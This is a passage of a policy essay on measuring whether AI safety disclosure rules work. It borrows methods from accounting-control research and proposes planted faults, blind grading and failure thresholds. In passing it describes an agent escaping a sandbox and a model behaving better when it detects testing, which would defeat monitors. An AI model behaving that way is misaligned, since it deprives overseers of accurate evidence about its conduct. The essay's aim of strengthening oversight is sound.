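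The last column shows how a change in coverage can distort a total. The share of ineffective controls rose from 10.8 to 15.9 percent in 2007 because small companies had just begun to file management assessments, even though auditors were finding fewer weaknesses. The SEC's 2026 proposal to exempt more companies from the audit of controls could have the opposite effect, lowering the number of adverse audit opinions even if no company changed its controls.

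Analysts disagree about what caused the most recent fall. *Trends in Public Company Material Weaknesses* (2025), by the accounting firm Moss Adams, found that the share of companies with ineffective controls dropped from over 26 percent in 2021 to just over 15 percent in 2024, and took this as a sign that companies were fixing their weaknesses. Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*, the newest edition of the Audit Analytics series, runs to 2025 and shows a second consecutive yearly fall, but attributes it to companies leaving the data. About a third of the decline came from special purpose acquisition companies, shells that list on an exchange to merge with a private business. Many of them had reported weaknesses after the SEC issued new guidance in April 2021, and most of the shells then disappeared.

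Ideagen's explanation fits the other evidence better. Repeat reports made up 76 percent of management's adverse reports in 2025, the highest share in the series. Moss Adams also found that most adverse reports came from repeat filers. Only 15 percent of the companies with ineffective controls in 2021 reported effective ones a year later, while 22 percent filed no assessment.

An AI regulator could avoid some of this confusion by tracking the same developers and controls from year to year. It should also publish the number of controls tested, since 12 weaknesses in 300 controls is a much lower rate than 12 in 40.

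### What a warning predicts

A better check is to compare warnings with what happened afterwards. Donelson, Ege and McInnis did this for accounting fraud in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (2015 working paper, published in a journal in 2017). They collected 14,093 audit opinions on internal controls for financial years ending between November 2004 and December 2007, of which 1,488 reported a material weakness. They then used settled class actions and federal enforcement cases to find frauds that emerged within three years of each opinion. They counted an opinion only if the auditor had filed it at least a week before the fraud emerged, because auditors often report a weakness once a fraud is public.

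The search found 127 frauds. A weakness report preceded 36 of them (28 percent), but those 36 cases amount to only 2.4 percent of the 1,488 weakness reports.

The first rate shows how much an early-warning system misses, here 91 of 127 frauds. The second shows how often a warning is followed by the event. For every report that preceded a revealed fraud, about 40 did not. The two rates are easy to confuse. The American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule* (2017), a press release about the study, puts the second rate at 8.5 percent, apparently because it divides all 127 frauds, including the 91 that came without warning, by the number of weakness reports.

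Warnings can be useful even if fraud seldom follows them. Fraud is rare to begin with, and a company that repairs its controls after a warning may prevent it. A comparison with similar companies is more informative. Donelson and colleagues matched 1,406 of the weakness reports with clean opinions on companies of similar size, finances and complexity. Frauds followed 35 of the weakness reports and 13 of the clean opinions, so fraud was about 2.7 times as common after a weakness report. In Brooks's *Sarbanes-Oxley Is a Warning System for Fraud*, McInnis compares this to a food that doubles the risk of a certain cancer while leaving the overall risk low.

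The 28 percent of frauds that had a warning should also be compared with the share expected by chance. About 10.6 percent of all opinions reported a weakness, and each fraud had an average of 1.8 opinions in the three years before it. If auditors had handed out weakness reports at random, up to 19 percent of the frauds would have had a warning. The actual reports did better than that, but by less than the 28 percent alone suggests. An AI developer that reported a weakness in every control every quarter would have warned of every incident, so a regulator should publish the share of incidents that had a warning alongside the share of all reports that disclosed a weakness.

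Deciding which warnings match which events is hard. Of the 36 frauds with a warning, 27 were already under way when the auditor reported the weakness, but only five of these involved a weakness in the part of the accounts where the fraud was taking place. Weaknesses that affected the whole company, such as unqualified accounting staff or poor control of subsidiaries, predicted fraud, but weaknesses confined to one process did not.

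Suppose an AI developer reports that its safety staff cannot delay a release, and six months later an agent escapes from a sandbox that nobody had finished testing. A regulator that counted only warnings about the sandbox would record a miss, even though the report had identified the underlying problem. Applied to the fraud data, this strict rule would count five of the 27 warnings. A regulator could publish both a strict count and a looser one that includes warnings about underlying problems, and have people outside the agency match the warnings to incidents.

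### Thirty percent of how many?

Of the 448 restating companies in Rice, Weber and Wu's study that ever admitted a weakness, 134 had reported it in advance, an advance-warning rate of 30 percent. The sample is large enough that the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data, is fairly narrow, from about 26 to 34 percent. There is more uncertainty about the companies that never admitted a weakness.

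Now suppose that 20 AI incidents reveal weaknesses, and that developers had reported six of them in advance. The rate is again 30 percent, but the interval runs from about 12 to 54 percent. The data would be consistent with both a critic's claim that developers report one weakness in eight and a lobbyist's claim that they report more than half. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a reform that raised the true rate from 30 to 50 percent, a regulator would need roughly 93 incidents before the reform and 93 after it, which is more than anyone should want to occur.

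The real uncertainty would be even greater, because the calculation treats the incidents as independent. If 12 of the 20 came from one developer, they might reflect how that company is managed more than the effect of the rule.

### Where the accounting comparison fails

Restatements gave researchers a list of past errors, though an imperfect one, because companies help decide what goes on it. A company that considers an old error immaterial can correct the figures in its next report without reissuing the old accounts, which accountants call a "little r" restatement. WilmerHale's *SEC OCA Waves Big Red Flag About “Little R” Restatements* (2022) reports that these rose from 35 percent of all restatements in 2005 to 76 percent in 2020, and that the SEC's acting chief accountant was skeptical of companies' judgments about materiality. The total number of restatements also fluctuates, falling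 from 477 in 2024 to 391 in 2025 according to Ideagen's *Financial restatements report*. An imperfect list is still much better than none, but AI developers have no established duty to correct old safety claims.

Accounting researchers also had thousands of companies to study and could compare those just above a legal threshold with those just below it. Researchers couldn't make that comparison for a rule that covers perhaps 20 frontier developers. If all the developers improve after the rule takes effect, the cause might be the rule, better monitoring software or fear after a well-publicized incident.

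AI development also moves faster than the research on audit opinions did. In the study by Donelson and colleagues, the median fraud surfaced 464 days after the auditor's opinion, and the researchers had to allow more time for lawsuits to end. Their results on opinions from 2004 to 2007 were published in 2017. A developer releasing a major model every 110 days could release four in 464 days, so the model a warning described might be out of use before anyone learned whether the warning was right.

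The worst harms are too rare for their frequency to show whether a disclosure rule works. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance each year, and the rule cuts this to 0.5 percent. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years is then about 95 percent with the rule and 90 percent without it, so a decade without one would provide almost no evidence about whether the rule had halved the risk.

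Finally, a model may act differently when a situation looks like a test, whereas a company's accounts stay the same when an auditor examines them. A monitor could record no misbehavior during a month of tests only because the model behaved well under testing. The developer would then have learned little about how the model behaves in normal use or whether the monitor can catch misbehavior.

### Planting faults

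A regulator can get around several of these problems by planting weaknesses. It would agree on a harmless fault with one person at the developer, preferably the chief audit executive, and tell nobody else. They might switch off a classifier on a route that carries only test traffic, or send a monitor's alerts to an unread inbox while a second team quietly reads the alerts. A script could then imitate an agent trying to turn off logging. The script follows fixed instructions, so it wouldn't behave better during a test, as a real agent might.

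The regulator knows when each planted fault began and how serious it would have been if real, so it can measure separately what staff find and what the company reports, which the restatement data could not do directly. Suppose it plants 20 faults. If staff find 16 and the company reports six, managers are withholding findings. If staff find only seven and the company reports six, the company is candid but tests badly. The advance-warning rate is 30 percent in both cases, but the two problems need different remedies.

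Testing each developer with 20 faults a year would be enough to identify a very poor performer. If finding fewer than 12 within 30 days counted as failure, a developer that normally finds 80 percent of its faults would fail in about 1 percent of years, while one that normally finds 40 percent would fail in about 94 percent. Developers in between would be harder to classify.

Planted faults will tend to be ones that regulators can imagine, and they will probably be easier to find than real ones. Copying past failures, such as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, would make them more realistic. The chief audit executive might also warn colleagues about the planted faults. To check for this, the regulator could have an outside auditor plant a few faults in systems where a mistake could do no damage, without telling the executive.

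### A second opinion without the first grade

Planted faults test whether a developer notices and reports a weakness, but not whether it grades difficult real cases honestly. To test the grading, a regulator could draw 40 cases at random from a developer's full list of weaknesses, including those the developer considers minor, remove the developer's name and grades, and ask outsiders to grade them. METR's reviews of Anthropic showed how much a second reader can add, but METR knew Anthropic's conclusions when it did the reviews.

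Some disagreement is inevitable, so its direction matters more than its amount. Suppose the developer and the outsiders disagree on 12 of the 40 cases. If the developer has no bias, the outsiders should give the more severe grade in about half of those 12. They would do so in ten or more only about 2 percent of the time, so luck would be a poor explanation for that result. Two teams of outsiders should grade every case separately. If the teams disagree with each other as often as with the developer, the definition is probably too vague, and it would be unfair to blame the developer.

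Outsiders' standards can also change over time. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 26 percent of the audits it inspected at the four largest accounting firms in 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) points out that such a fall would normally slow as it neared zero, but this one accelerated.

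Inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each firm in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, so luck can't easily explain the change. The firms may have improved, but inspectors choose most audits based on assessed risk, so a different selection could also have changed the result. The PCAOB's budget fell by 9 percent and its staff by about 5 percent, according to the trade news site Canadian Accountant, but those cuts seem too small to explain so large a drop. Inspectors still found deficiencies in about a third of the audits they reviewed at two smaller firms, which is some evidence that inspections didn't become less rigorous in general.

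Comparing the findings with restatements would not settle the matter, because a poorly supported audit opinion can still be correct. Only one of the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*. An AI regulator could detect drift in the grading standard more directly by mixing ten old cases into each year's sample. If outsiders graded those cases more leniently than their predecessors had, the standard would have loosened, even if developers' controls had also changed.

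### Incidents, leaks and old logs

The advance-warning rate is still worth calculating for AI, as long as nobody relies on it alone. Each time an incident, a leak or an outside test exposes a serious weakness, the regulator should record whether the developer had already reported it. A report should count only if the developer sent it before anyone, including the developer, knew of the incident.

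Unlike most companies with bad accounts, developers can also keep detailed logs of what their models did and search them for old failures. Anthropic's fourth break-in was found in old transcripts. A rule could require developers to keep their logs for two years and search them again every six months with the best detector they have at the time. Any new finding would go on the list, much like a restatement. The regulator would have to repeat some of the searches itself, because otherwise a developer that searched carelessly would seem to have fewer past failures.

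Even a few incidents can be enough to show that a disclosure rule is working very badly. If developers reported 30 percent of weaknesses in advance, there would be about a 6 percent chance that none of the first eight incidents was preceded by a warning. If five or fewer of the first 20 incidents were preceded by a warning, the true rate would very probably be below half. Six warnings would also be disappointing, but would not be enough evidence to draw that conclusion.

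### How long the news takes

A regulator can get useful data from delays even when nobody has been hurt. A delay has two parts, the time a developer takes to discover a weakness and the time it then takes to report it. With Anthropic's false police tip, discovery took 72 days and reporting took nine, so a reporting deadline would have affected only the last nine days.

The average time before discovery can be misleading when the weaknesses are real. A developer that starts searching thoroughly may uncover year-old faults, which would make its average worse because its testing had improved. Planted faults are a fairer measure because the company has the same chance to find each one from the day it is planted. To measure the time between discovery and report, the regulator can use real weaknesses, but it should take the discovery date from tickets and messages, not from the developer's own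 form.

### When to change the law

The legislature should write into the statute what would count as failure before the first results arrive, while neither developers nor regulators know which thresholds would suit them. The figures below are judgments, but they are specific enough that a rule could fail to meet them.

| Measure | Result that counts as failure | First thing to change |
|---|---|---|
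| Planted faults found | Fewer than 12 of 20 within 30 days | More frequent tests and more outside auditing |
| Planted faults reported | More than two of those found go unreported | Higher penalties for concealment, or more credit for reporting |
| Grades compared with outsiders' | At least 10 of 12 disagreements show the developer was too lenient | Let the auditor set the grade |
| Grades compared between two outside teams | They disagree on more than a quarter of cases | Clearer definition, with worked examples |
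| Warnings before incidents and leaks | None before the first eight, or five or fewer before the first 20 | Depends on whether developers had known; planted faults help to show this |
| Time from discovery to early notice | More than one in ten notices miss the 72-hour deadline | Fines for lateness, or a shorter form |

The regulator should handle a failure at one developer. If most developers fail the same test two years in a row, the legislature should revise the rule. The two-year threshold allows for a difficult first year. The legislature should schedule a review every two years, starting two years after the first reports. Someone other than the regulator should conduct it, because the regulator would otherwise be judging its own work. For a federal law, the Government Accountability Office would be a natural choice.

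The review needs a baseline. If the regulator plants the first set of faults six months before the requirement takes effect, later results will show whether developers have improved, though not whether the requirement caused the improvement.

A death or serious injury should trigger an immediate review, and the right response would depend on what the developer had done. If it hid the weakness illegally, the problem is probably enforcement. If it followed the rule and reasonably graded the weakness as minor, the definition is too narrow. If it reported the weakness on time and people were still killed or seriously injured, faster or fuller reports may not be enough, and the regulator may need more power to restrict a model's use.

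The legislature should also be willing to repeal the duty if, after four years, developers find and repair no more planted faults than they did at the baseline and no report has led another developer to fix the same weakness. In that case, the rule would be costing each large developer about $31 million a year, by the earlier estimate, for very little benefit, and the people who write and check the reports could be testing controls instead.
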